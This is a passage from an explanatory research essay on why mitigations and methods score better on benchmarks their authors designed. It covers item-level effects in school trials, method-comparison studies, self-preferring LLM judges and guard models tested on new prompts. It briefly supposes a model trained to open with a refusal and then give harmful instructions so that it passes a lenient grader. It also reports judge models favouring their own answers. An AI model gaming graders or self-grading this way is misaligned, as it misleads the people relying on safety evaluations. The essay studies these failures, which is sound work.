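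Finally, the argument for excluding authors' own measures depends on better ones being available. If the outside benchmarks for a dangerous behaviour contain few relevant questions, or score answers inaccurately, a mitigation could work and still do poorly on them. Discounting the authors' result would then replace an estimate that may be too high with one that may be too low.

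## Where the extra effect comes from

The extra improvement on an author's own test may be real but narrow, or it may be an artefact. Which it is depends partly on which questions the improvement comes from. A programme seldom helps equally with every question. Suppose a reading programme improves pupils' vocabulary in general and also happens to use the word "harbour" every week. Its pupils will do slightly better on most vocabulary questions and much better on one about harbours. The extra improvement on that question is an item-specific effect, the part of a programme's effect on one question that isn't explained by improvement in the ability the whole test measures.

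### The parts of a measured effect

Apart from chance differences between the groups of pupils, a trial's result is the sum of three parts:

measured effect = effect on the ability + average item-specific effect + scoring and reporting bias

The last part is whatever marking and reporting add to the effect. A marker who knows which pupils had the programme may mark their borderline answers more generously, or the researchers may report only the section of the test on which those pupils did best.

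Only the effect on the ability should carry over to another test of the same ability. Item-specific effects are tied to particular questions, and another test has different questions. If an outsider writes those questions without regard to the programme, it will affect some unusually strongly and others unusually weakly, so the item-specific effects should average about zero. Scoring and reporting bias comes from the people who ran the study, and new markers with no stake in the result won't necessarily share it.

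The line between the first two parts depends on what counts as the ability. The extra gain on "harbour" is item-specific if the ability is English vocabulary, but part of the effect on the ability if that means knowledge of the words in the programme. So two people who agree about every pupil's answers can still disagree about how much of the result is real.

### An author who chooses the questions

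Suppose a programme raises an ability by 0.10 SD and also has item-specific effects, which average zero across the possible questions, with an SD of 0.20. A researcher drafts 40 questions and keeps the 20 on which she expects the programme to have the largest effect. If the item-specific effects follow a bell curve, the top half averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean. If she predicted perfectly, her selection would add 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16 SD, to the result.

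Her predictions will be worse than that. If they correlate 0.5 with the true item-specific effects, she gets half the benefit, and the expected result is

0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.18 SD

This is nearly twice the effect on the ability, although she marked every answer correctly and reported everything. She may not have been trying to favour the programme, because a teacher who knows the lessons well tends to think of questions that the lessons help with.

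An outsider who writes 20 questions without knowing the programme would also miss the true figure, but could land above or below it. The typical error from the choice of questions would be 0.20 / √20, or about 0.045 SD, and the outsider can reduce it by writing more questions. The researcher's extra 0.08 SD stays the same if she drafts 400 questions and keeps 200, because she is still keeping the half she expects to respond best.

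### How unevenly programmes affect questions

Researchers need each pupil's answer to each question to look for item-specific effects in real trials, but few studies publish this data. Gilbert and Soland found it for 54 outcome measures, 35 of them researcher-made, from their 32 trials. For each measure, they fitted a model in which a pupil's chance of a correct answer depends on the pupil's ability, how easy the question is and how strongly the programme affects answers to that particular question.

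The SD of item-specific effects averaged 0.20 on the researchers' own tests, compared with 0.10 on independent tests. Overall effects were typically 0.05 SD larger on tests where this SD was 0.1 higher. But allowing for this variation reduced the gap in overall effect between the two kinds of test by only about 15%, from 0.14 to 0.12 SD. That reduction is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval around 0.12 runs from 0.05 to 0.19. The number of questions, the reliability of the test and the range of difficulty did not explain the gap either.

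Item-specific effects could cause more than 15% of the gap. In Gilbert and Soland's model, the item-specific effects on each test average zero by construction, so any effect shared by all the questions counts towards the programme's main effect. For example, if every word on a vocabulary test came from the lessons and every question got the same boost of 0.50 SD, the item-specific effects would not vary, and the model would treat the full 0.50 SD as an improvement in vocabulary.

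More variation doesn't always mean more bias, either. In the worked example, the 20 questions that the researcher kept would have item-specific effects with an SD of about 0.18, slightly less than the 0.20 among the questions she drafted. If she predicted each question's effect perfectly, her selection would add twice as much to the result, but the SD would fall to 0.12 because choosing well from a common pool leaves questions with more similar effects. The greater variation on researchers' tests therefore needs another explanation, such as researchers writing some questions that are much closer to the lessons than others. Gilbert and Soland similarly suggest that researchers try to match their questions to the programme but can't always tell in advance which ones will match best.

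A first-grade vocabulary test in their data shows how much one question can matter. The average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on "settle", one of the 24 words, was more than 3 SD. The programme reportedly did not teach that word directly. If the average is a simple one, the other 23 words averaged about 0.4 SD, so "settle" added roughly 0.1 SD to the result. Gilbert and Soland also cite an analysis of 15 trials by Ahmed and colleagues, in which leaving out a single question reduced one trial's effect by 40%.

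### A check for outlying questions

In *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects are Unduly Dependent on the Specific Outcome Measure Used*, Halpin and Gilbert (2024) take a more direct approach by comparing a trial's ordinary result with an estimate that gives little or no weight to questions with unusual effects.

They start by fitting a model of the test separately to the treated pupils and the comparison pupils, with the average ability in each group set to zero. Any improvement then appears as questions becoming easier. They convert this into an effect for each question:

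effect on a question = (easiness for treated pupils − easiness for comparison pupils) / slope

The slope measures how sharply a question separates strong pupils from weak ones. Dividing by it puts the effects on all the questions on the same scale, in standard deviations of ability. If the programme improved only the ability, these effects should all be the same apart from chance.

The naive estimate is the plain average of these effects. The robust estimate is a weighted average that gives a question less weight the further its effect is from the others, and none once the difference is statistically significant. Halpin and Gilbert then test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

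Suppose a test has ten questions, with an effect of 0.10 SD on seven of them and 0.50 SD on the other three. The naive estimate is 0.22. With enough pupils, the robust estimate is 0.10, because the three outlying questions drop out. Those questions therefore raised the result by 0.12. Halpin (2024), in *Differential Test Functioning via Robust Scaling*, treats this difference as an effect size in its own right.

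Now suppose that six of the ten questions show 0.50 and four show 0.10. The naive estimate is 0.34, but the robust estimate is 0.50, because the procedure picks out the most common effect. A researcher who matched most of a test to the lessons would get a robust estimate even higher than the naive one. The method is guaranteed to find the effect on the ability only if fewer than half of the questions have item-specific effects, or if those effects are all different. If they are all different, two unaffected questions are enough in a very large sample. The two estimates can also agree when both are wrong. In an artificial example from Halpin, three questions have effects of 1, 4 and 10, and both estimates are 5, which is not the effect on any of the questions.

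The method can miss real differences too. Halpin and Gilbert simulated a 16-question test with 500 pupils in each group and a true effect of 0.40 SD. The check detected a problem in 61% of the simulations when the programme had no effect on four of the questions, and in 33% when it had no effect on two.

Halpin and Gilbert then applied their method to 34 outcome measures from 22 real trials. The naive and robust estimates differed significantly for eight measures, three of them from one study. In 13 measures, at least a tenth of the questions had effects so unusual that they received no weight, while in 11, every question received some weight. Effects were 0.30 SD larger on researcher-made tests than on independent ones. When they allowed for the size of the difference between the two estimates, this gap fell by about half, to 0.16 SD.

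### Why the estimates disagree

Halpin's research poster, *How Sensitive Are Treatment Effects to the Specific Outcome Measure Used?*, attributes a larger share of the gap, 68%, to item-level bias but does not explain the calculation. It reports effects of 0.30 SD on researchers' tests and 0.05 SD on independent ones. The first version of Gilbert and Soland's paper, from November 2024, also explained more of the gap than the 2026 version.

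| Analysis | Outcome measures | Gap before adjustment (SD) | Gap after adjustment (SD) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpin and Gilbert | 34 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 47% |
| Gilbert and Soland, 2024 version | 45 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 38% |
| Gilbert and Soland, 2026 version | 54 | 0.14 | 0.12 | about 15% |
| Halpin's poster | not given | 0.25 | not given | 68% |

One reason for the differences is that the set of trials changed. Between their two versions, Gilbert and Soland dropped seven outcome measures, on topics such as social trust and attitudes to saving, and added 16. Seven of the new measures were independent, including six from a single trial in American kindergartens. The average effect on independent tests rose from 0.02 to 0.10 SD, while the average on researchers' tests barely changed, from 0.26 to 0.24. The gap therefore narrowed mostly because the average on independent tests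 rose. The SD of item-specific effects on independent tests also rose, from 0.06 to 0.10, so variation in these effects could explain less of the remaining gap.

Gilbert and Soland adjust for the variation in item-specific effects, which can be large even when high and low effects cancel out. Halpin and Gilbert adjust for the absolute difference between the naive and robust estimates, which is closer to the bias they are looking for. However, the naive estimate is also the result they are trying to explain. If treated pupils are lucky on one question, both the naive estimate and the difference go up, so the two will seem related even if there is no bias.

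In their regression, a 0.10 SD increase in the difference went with an effect about 0.15 SD larger. If the difference simply measured how much too high the naive estimate was, the effect should grow by only 0.10 SD. At that one-to-one rate, the difference would explain roughly 0.09 of the 0.30 SD gap, or a little under a third.

The gap that remains after adjustment varies much less, from 0.12 to 0.16 SD. The three analyses share many of the same trials, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it still suggests that neither method explains most of the gap in the trials studied so far, at least when the independent tests cover more than a few programmes. About half of Halpin and Gilbert's 11 independent measures came from one publication, which could easily have made their original gap too large.

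Halpin and Gilbert have since rewritten the paper as *Testing Whether Reported Treatment Effects Are Unduly Influenced by Item-Level Heterogeneity*. They report that the plain average often overestimated the effect on the ability, more noticeably on researchers' tests. This supports the direction of their earlier finding but doesn't establish how much of the gap the overestimation explains.

### What one correct answer is worth

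Effect sizes can also differ because scores vary more on some tests than on others. On researcher-made reading tests, one more correct answer can equal anything from 0.08 to 0.80 standard deviations (SD). It equals 0.08 SD if pupils' scores have an SD of 12.5 questions, and 0.80 SD if they have an SD of 1.25 questions. A programme that taught every pupil the answer to one more question would look ten times as effective on the second test.

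This multiplies the other three parts of the sum rather than adding to them, so an effect size can be large even if pupils learned very little. The researcher-made tests in Gilbert and Soland's data had 21 questions on average, compared with 41 on the independent tests, and one had only four. Researchers' tests may also cover material that comparison pupils have never met. If nearly all of those pupils score close to zero, the scores have little spread, and a small gain produces a large effect size.

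Random error works in the opposite direction. It spreads scores out, which multiplies the effect size by the square root of the test's reliability. Average reliability was 0.75 on the researchers' tests and 0.87 on the independent ones, so effects calculated from raw scores would be about 13% too small on the researchers' tests and 7% too small on the independent ones. Correcting for this would widen the gap slightly. Gilbert and Soland do correct for it, and they measure effects against the spread of pupils' underlying ability rather than of raw scores. Test length therefore shouldn't explain much of their gap, but a narrow range of ability among pupils still could.

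### Artefact or narrow improvement

An effect can be real even if it is larger on some questions than on others. Halpin and Gilbert describe research on a common class of antidepressants, which improve patients' answers about mood on depression questionnaires more than their answers about physical symptoms such as appetite. This pattern fits what researchers know about how the drugs act on the brain. A check for outlying questions might flag the mood questions even though the patients really do feel better.

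Halpin and Gilbert's method can't tell these cases apart. A revised version of their paper discusses a test whose questions fell into two groups, one with clearly larger effects than the other. The questions with large effects might match the lessons too closely, the others might not match them closely enough, or one group might be easier. To find out, somebody would have to compare the questions with the lessons, but the researchers had only limited access to the tests themselves, according to Halpin's poster.

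The disagreement about sensitive measures also applies to the choice between the naive and robust estimates. Suppose a programme on fractions raises results by 0.40 SD on the three fraction questions in a 16-question maths test and has no effect on the rest. The naive estimate is 0.075 SD. With enough pupils, the robust estimate is zero, because it leaves out the only questions on which the programme worked.

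Wolf and Harbatkin conclude that researchers' own tests and independent tests measure only slightly overlapping abilities. This makes the problem worse, because the sum assumes that the two tests measure the same ability with different questions. If they measure different abilities, the first part of the sum can differ too, and the gap may include a real difference between, say, learning the words in a programme and improving vocabulary in general. The weak overlap favours the "real but narrow" reading, but it isn't strong evidence, because artefacts that vary from test to test would also make results on the two kinds of test agree less.

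The result for "settle" doesn't fit either reading well. If the programme did not teach the word, the pupils weren't simply repeating an answer from the lessons, but such a large effect on one word is weak evidence about their vocabulary in general. They may have met "settle" in a story or through another word that the programme did teach.

The evidence shows that a few questions sometimes inflate a result, and that this happens more on researchers' own tests, but it doesn't show that most of the gap is an artefact. The unexplained 0.12 to 0.16 SD could be a real but narrow effect of lessons that help with every question on a matching test. It could also come from biased scoring and reporting, or from other differences between the trials. Differences between trials can't explain all of it, because Wolf and Harbatkin also found a gap within trials.

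### The same parts in a benchmark

For an AI mitigation, the effect on an ability corresponds to the change in how often the model misbehaves across all the situations that a benchmark represents. The other parts correspond to aspects of how a team builds and scores the benchmark.

Prompt selection produces item-specific effects, much as the choice of questions does in a school test. Teams also often collect prompts on which an existing model fails, which can create a bias that has no close equivalent in most classroom trials. Suppose a model fails on 200 of 1,000 prompts, and the team keeps those 200 as its benchmark. The team then retrains the model in a way that changes which prompts it fails on but not how many. If the new model fails on 120 of the old 200 and on 80 of the others, its overall failure rate is still 20%, but its failure rate on the benchmark has fallen from 100% to 60%.

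Prompt format can affect every item. If all the prompts describe a dilemma and offer two actions, a mitigation that teaches the model to pick the more cautious option will raise scores on all of them, but perhaps won't help in a conversation where nobody lists the options. Since the boost is similar on every prompt, a search for outlying items would probably miss it, just as Halpin and Gilbert's check would miss a test that copied the lessons throughout.

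Grader instructions are like an exam's mark scheme. If a team told a judge model to pass any answer that contains a refusal, a mitigation that trained the tested model to begin with "I can't help with that" and then give the harmful instructions anyway would score perfectly. The error would come from the scoring, even if the prompts were entirely fair.

The choice of metric can change how large an improvement looks. Suppose a judge rates the harm in each answer from 1 to 10, and the team counts a rating of 8 or more as a failure. If every answer moves from 8 to 7, the failure rate falls from 100% to zero, but the average rating falls by only one point. A team that calculates both figures and reports only the more impressive one also adds reporting bias.

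## Papers that introduce a computational method

Researchers who publish a new algorithm for analysing data usually compare it with older ones on data sets they chose themselves. If new algorithms look better in the papers that introduce them than they do later, coaching by teachers can't be the reason.

New methods do well in the papers that introduce them. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) collected 28 prominent papers on ways of picking the most informative variables in a data set before training a model on it. On average, the new method beat every older method in the comparison on 78% of the data sets. The figure was 100% in papers from before 2010, which used an average of 3.4 data sets and 2.6 older methods. It was 68.5% in papers from the 2020s, which used an average of 11 data sets and 7.7 older methods. Beating eight methods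 is harder than beating three, so the win rate would probably have fallen even if authors' bias had stayed the same.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for variants of SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare category to help a model learn to recognize it. In the papers that introduced them, the variants beat the original in 79% of comparisons that had a winner. Independent researchers found that such gains shrank when they used stronger learning algorithms and tuned the cut-off for assigning a case to the rare category.

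These win rates don't prove bias, because real progress would also produce them.

### The same two methods, tested again

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) accounts for progress in the methods it compares. It examines methods for cleaning the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks at about 450,000 places in human DNA. Dozens of these methods exist, and researchers have compared them many times.

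Suppose a paper introduces method B and reports that it does better than an older method, A. A later paper introduces method C and compares it with both. Its authors want C to win, but they have no obvious reason to care whether A beats B. Buchka and colleagues therefore treated the later paper's comparison of A and B as neutral, along with comparisons in papers that introduced no method. They looked for pairs of methods that had been compared both in the paper introducing the newer one and in at least one neutral paper, and recorded which method did better each time.

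| Unit of comparison | Newer method better, introducing papers | Newer method better, neutral papers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Sub-studies within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

A tie counts as half a win. The first row uses each paper's overall ranking and covers 19 pairs of methods. The second row counts each experiment separately and covers 28 pairs. The figure for introducing papers is lower in the second row because even a method's own authors often report that it lost on some criterion.

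Both columns concern the same methods, so if B really is better than A, it should still be better when somebody else tests it. Progress raises the newer method's win rate in both columns, so it can't explain the difference between them. It can explain why the neutral figure is above 50%, the average for two equally good methods. Measured from 50%, the newer methods' lead fell from 44.7 points to 14.3, or to about a third, when the comparison was neutral. The sub-studies give almost the same fraction.

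Buchka and colleagues recorded which method won but not by how much, so their result doesn't mean that authors exaggerate improvements threefold. A method whose lead shrinks from ten points to one wins both times, while a tiny change can reverse a close comparison.

Buchka and colleagues' study has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. They didn't search the literature systematically or judge the quality of the papers. The person who extracted the results knew which papers introduced a method, expected those papers to report better results for it, and sometimes had to judge from an ambiguous graph which method did better. Methods also change between versions, and different teams use them with different preparatory steps. The same papers and methods recur in the data, so the team could not calculate confidence intervals. A pair of methods compared in many later papers also counts for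 more than a pair compared in only one.

Pairing doesn't remove the effect of luck, either. Methods that reached publication because they won by chance will win less often on a re-test, even if everyone was honest. Careless testing would also pull the neutral figure towards 50%, because mistakes in running the two methods make the result more random.

### What makes a comparison neutral

Boulesteix and Eugster define a neutral comparison as one whose authors are impartial, have no new method to promote, and choose the methods, data sets and criteria in a rational way. Somebody who published one of the compared methods six months earlier would probably not count as impartial.

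Many of the papers that Buchka and colleagues treated as neutral don't meet this standard, because their main purpose was to introduce a third method. Boulesteix and Eugster had considered using such papers and warned against relying on them too heavily. Authors spend most of their effort on their own method, so they may not get the best performance from the other two.

The result of a study that meets the full definition can still depend on small decisions. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses a comparison of 13 ways of predicting cancer patients' survival. It varies four decisions: which of the 18 data sets to include, how to measure accuracy, what to do when a method crashes, and how to combine results across data sets. This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 reasonable versions of the same study.

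Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one of the 288 versions, four ranked second at best, and the remaining method, which ignores everything about the individual patient, ranked third at best. A researcher would not need to try every version to favour one method. When Nießl and colleagues changed one decision at a time and kept whichever option helped a given method most, 11 of the methods needed at most two changes to reach the best rank this procedure could give them.

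The choice of accuracy measure and data sets made the most difference. A benchmark's author makes both choices, and they can change which method wins even if everybody runs the methods competently and reports the results honestly. An independent benchmark can therefore still be wrong, but its author has no reason to prefer the version in which one particular method wins.

### Each method on its rival's study design

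Buchka and colleagues showed that results changed when other people ran the comparison, but they couldn't show why, because those people also used different data, criteria and software settings. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment to find out, in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. They took two methods for the same task, reproduced each team's original results, and then tested each method on the other team's study design (the data sets, competing methods and criteria for success).

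They did this for two tasks. In the first, PINSPlus and NEMO group cancer patients by their molecular data, ideally so that the groups differ in how long patients survive. In the second, SFMEB and MBCdeg look for genes that are more active in one set of samples than in another. The second task used simulated data, so the correct answers were known.

| Method | On its own authors' design | On the rival team's design |
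|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly best of four methods | Fourth at best among eight |
| NEMO | Best overall, by a modest margin | Still best |
| SFMEB | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Worst in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg | Good, with occasional failures | Worst in 10 of 15 settings |

Three of the four methods did worse. When Nießl and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time, swapping the data sets had the largest effect. PINSPlus, for example, came first on survival whenever they used its authors' data, regardless of the competitors and criteria.

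This is surprising because both teams used the same public cancer archive. PINSPlus covered all ten cancer types in NEMO's study and found significant differences in survival for nine of them. But the two teams prepared the data differently. For one type of lung cancer, PINSPlus included 110 patients and NEMO included 341. These choices in data preparation, which most readers would skip over, seem to have been enough to turn the best method into a mediocre one.

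NEMO, the method that held up, was unusual because its developers tested it with a study they had already published. They had compared existing methods a year earlier and added NEMO to that comparison, so they could not have designed the study around NEMO's results. One method is not much evidence, but this is what we would expect if fixing the test in advance helps.

Nießl and colleagues don't accuse any of the four teams of rigging a test. They even found an error in the SFMEB team's scoring code that had made some competing methods look better than they were. They also give two explanations other than bias for the poorer results.

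The first is expertise, because a method's developers know how to set its parameters for unfamiliar data. Nießl and colleagues lacked that knowledge, so they mostly kept the original settings, and they fixed these before seeing any results to avoid favouring either method. PINSPlus's developers might have rescaled NEMO's data before running their method on it, which might have improved PINSPlus's results.

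The second is that methods for the same general task can suit different kinds of data. SFMEB's main advantage is that it needs no normalization, a step that adjusts for overall differences between samples and can go wrong. The SFMEB paper tested it on data where this was a real risk. The settings from the MBCdeg paper didn't carry that risk, so avoiding normalization helped SFMEB little there. NEMO can handle patients with missing measurements, but PINSPlus can't, so the experiment left those patients out.

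Christina Nießl returned to the experiment in her doctoral thesis, *Optimistic bias in the evaluation of statistical methods* (Sauer, 2025), published under the name Sauer. She defines optimistic bias as a systematic departure from what neutral researchers would have concluded about the same question, in the direction the authors hoped for. Measuring it would require several neutral teams to repeat each study and to match the authors' skill with every method. Such teams are hard to find because people who know a method well tend to like it. Authors also rarely define exactly which kinds of data their claims cover, so a poor result on new data may not contradict those claims.

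However, there is some direct evidence of motive. Sauer quotes a later preprint about MBCdeg, which explains the original claims of high performance by saying that "a new method needs to have some merits in order to be accepted" by most journals. That sentence is missing from the preprint's published version.

Boulesteix co-wrote Buchka and colleagues' study and both papers by Nießl and colleagues, and she supervised the thesis. Most of the careful evidence about this bias therefore comes from a group that had already argued it was a problem. The group has published its data and code, so its work is easier to check, but a replication by people who doubted the conclusion would be more useful than another study from the Munich group.

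### The two-by-two contrast

A swap of this kind can produce a single number for the advantage of being tested on one's own benchmark. Suppose one team develops mitigation A and benchmark a, and another develops mitigation B and benchmark b. Somebody then runs both mitigations on both benchmarks and records how many percentage points each takes off the failure rate:

| | Benchmark a | Benchmark b |
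|---|---|---|
| Mitigation A | 40 | 20 |
| Mitigation B | 25 | 35 |

Write Aa for A's result on benchmark a, and so on. The own-benchmark advantage is

½ × [(Aa − Ba) + (Bb − Ab)] = ½ × [(40 − 25) + (35 − 20)] = 15 points

To see why this works, suppose each result is the sum of the mitigation's general quality (q), how much improvement the benchmark tends to show (d), and a bonus (h) that applies only when a mitigation meets its own team's benchmark:

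- Aa = q(A) + d(a) + h
- Ba = q(B) + d(a)
- Bb = q(B) + d(b) + h
- Ab = q(A) + d(b)

Subtracting Ba from Aa removes d(a) and leaves q(A) − q(B) + h. Subtracting Ab from Bb removes d(b) and leaves q(B) − q(A) + h. Adding the two differences cancels the quality terms and leaves 2h. If A were 10 points better on both benchmarks, the first difference would rise to 25 and the second would fall to 5, but h would still be 15. In the table, the mitigations are equally good under this model, and benchmark a shows 5 points more improvement than b. Someone who read only the first team's paper would conclude that A was 15 points better than B, and someone who read only the second team's would conclude the opposite.

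The cancer methods PINSPlus and NEMO each beat the other on data from their own authors. PINSPlus found significant differences in survival in 25 of the 34 data sets from its authors, and NEMO found them in 16. On the data sets from NEMO's authors, NEMO did best by this criterion and PINSPlus was among the three worst.

The formula assumes that the effects add together, which may not be true. Suppose no mitigation has an advantage on its own benchmark, but every mitigation has half as much effect on benchmark b as on a. A takes 40 points off the failure rate on a and 20 on b, while B takes off 20 and 10. The formula gives ½ × [(40 − 20) + (10 − 20)], or 5 points, although the true advantage is zero. Ratios avoid this mistake, since (40 / 20) × (10 / 20) = 1, which means no advantage. It is sensible to calculate both and to be suspicious if they lead to different conclusions.

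The result is also an average across the two teams. The original table would look the same if team A's benchmark gave A's mitigation a 30-point bonus, team B's benchmark gave B's mitigation none, and A's mitigation were really 15 points worse than B's. With only four results, nobody can tell which team has the advantage.

A more serious problem is that h could reflect either inflation or legitimate specialisation. If team A worked on flattery in medical conversations and team B on flattery in legal advice, each mitigation could get its bonus by being better at what its own benchmark tests. But if both teams wanted to reduce flattery in general, and each tuned its mitigation to the wording of its own prompts, the same four numbers would overstate both teams' success.

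More teams would help with the average. Alignment researchers could run such a crossed evaluation on their own mitigations. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) suggests a more permanent separation for statistical methods, in which developers test new methods on an existing shared benchmark instead of designing one at the same time.

### Language models that write or grade the test

People can't set aside what they know about their own method, so it is hard to change only a test's author. Researchers can do this easily with language models by having one model write a test, giving it to several others, and then swapping their roles.

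In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write and grade translation tests. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of several languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English, and the model that had written a text graded its translations. The table gives each translator's average rank, where lower is better.

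| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. The two-by-two contrast works here too, with the subtractions reversed because low ranks are good. For Gemini and Claude, it gives

½ × [(1.56 − 1.22) + (1.46 − 1.12)] = 0.34 of a rank

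It gives 0.30 for Gemini and GPT-4.1, and 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

Xu and colleagues measure the advantage slightly differently, as the gap between a model's rank on its own test and its average rank on the other two. The advantage was 0.26 of a rank for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude. When they kept the model-written texts but had an unrelated scoring program grade the translations, it fell to 0.12, 0.24 and 0.09 respectively. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage seems to have come from writing the test, and most of Claude's from grading it. The models also favoured their own translations when grading translations of human-written texts.

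Part of the reason is that models write repetitively in their weaker languages. Over a fifth of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara repeated phrases abnormally often, and models translated their own repetitive text better than other models did. When Xu and colleagues kept only the 50 most varied texts from each model, the advantage from writing the test shrank for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and disappeared for Claude.

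The models also wrote easier texts when they had to supply translations with them, which suggests they avoided what they couldn't translate.

The effect was much weaker for translation out of English. Xu and colleagues report that it was also close to zero for general chat questions in English and Korean, although their figures for GPT-4.1 don't really support this. GPT-4.1's advantage was about 0.2 of a rank in English and hardly larger in Bemba. Most safety benchmarks are in English, so the large effects in Bemba are a poor guide to how much a model would gain from writing a safety benchmark.

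To study grading alone, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had both people and the same nine models score them. A model that gives its own answers high marks might simply have written good answers, so they used a regression to account for quality. In simplified form,

model's score = judge's usual leniency + slope × human score + bonus for its own answers

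If the slope is 0.8, the bonus is 0.25, the leniency term is zero and people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a positive bonus, some older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The actual bonuses were much smaller than 0.25, but nearly all the models had high scores, so a difference of 0.02 was enough to matter when comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

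The regression relies on accurate human scores. The raters often disagreed on some qualities, and any real difference they missed could look like favouritism. The results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models.

*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how much of a test-writer's advantage is an artefact. Seven models wrote tests of maths and language understanding, with answer keys, then took their own tests and one another's. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group, and subtracted the same ratio on a benchmark written by people. The models' average advantage on their own tests was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. With that average advantage, a model that matched the reference group's average on the human benchmark would score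 about 10% above the group's average on its own maths test.

To find out why, Yuan and colleagues changed one feature of the test at a time:

| What came from the model being tested | Advantage in maths | Advantage in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key, for questions people had written | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| The choice of questions, reworded and with a new key | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The wording, for questions people had written | 0.021 | 0.006 |

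They measured these separately, so the figures don't add up exactly to the total. When they needed new wording or a new key, they used a stronger model, o3-mini, instead of people. Some of the tested models were probably also trained on the human benchmarks, which would make the models' advantage on their own tests look smaller than it was.

Even so, the answer key clearly mattered most. About one in eight of the models' answers was wrong, by o3-mini's judgement, and a model that repeats its own mistake when it takes the test is marked correct. That gain isn't specialisation. The choice of questions might partly reflect what a model is good at, but it contributed far less.

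A safety team could run into the same problem if it uses one model to write both the training examples for a mitigation and the answer key for its benchmark. The model being trained would learn to repeat the answer key's mistakes, which would then be scored as improvements on the benchmark.

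## Safety filters and detectors on tests their authors did not choose

A guard model is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, so that a company can block the unsafe ones. Developers have published many of their guard models, so outsiders can easily test them on unfamiliar prompts.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards, most of them from large companies such as Meta, Google and IBM. The test had 1,300 prompts from public data sets and 145 new ones that Young wrote. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the best guard overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The eight other guards for which Young gives this comparison also did worse on the new prompts.

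These figures exaggerate the fall for some of the guards. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guard that let every prompt through would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, although it would block nothing in either.

Young also reports how many harmful prompts each guard blocked overall, which is enough to estimate the figure for each set. The last two columns of the table are calculated as if every guard let through all ten new harmless prompts, which gives the largest fall consistent with Young's figures.

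| Guard model | Correct, public prompts | Correct, new prompts | Harmful prompts blocked, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts blocked, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 22% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 43% |
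| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 24% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 47% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 51% | 46% |

Unlike Qwen3Guard's fall, LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall of 26 points almost disappears, because LlamaGuard missed most of the harmful prompts in both sets. The three guards that did best on the public prompts also fell furthest, as we would expect if their developers had fitted them to similar prompts. But a guard that blocks only 22% of harmful prompts has little room to get worse, so some of this pattern would appear even without such fitting.

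Young suggests two explanations. The guards may have overfitted, learning the typical style of public benchmark prompts instead of how to recognize harm. Or the developers may have trained them on some of the benchmark prompts, which researchers call contamination. Young accepts that the results can't prove contamination and that the new prompts may be a different kind of problem.

The new prompts do seem harder than the public ones. Many of the public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while most of the new ones present the request as ordinary professional work. Some of the labels are also debatable. Young's counts imply that a guard should block a question about which household chemicals people should never mix, though most people would consider the answer sensible safety advice. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but they could have shared a strict idea of harm.

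The public prompts came from academic and community collections, not from the companies that made the guards, so the study tests whether guards were fitted to public prompts more directly than it tests the effect of authorship. If anything, the new prompts are the test that could favour its own author, Young, because a study of how guards fail is more striking if they fail often. Young acknowledges that the new prompts may be biased towards kinds that were expected to succeed.

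Young also ran five of the guards with seven different sets of instructions and suggested that a guard with stable scores might generalize better. But Qwen3Guard, whose score varied the least of the five, by only about one point, had the largest fall on new prompts. ShieldGemma-2B's score varied by almost 21 points, so whoever chooses the instructions can substantially change a guard's result without changing the test prompts.

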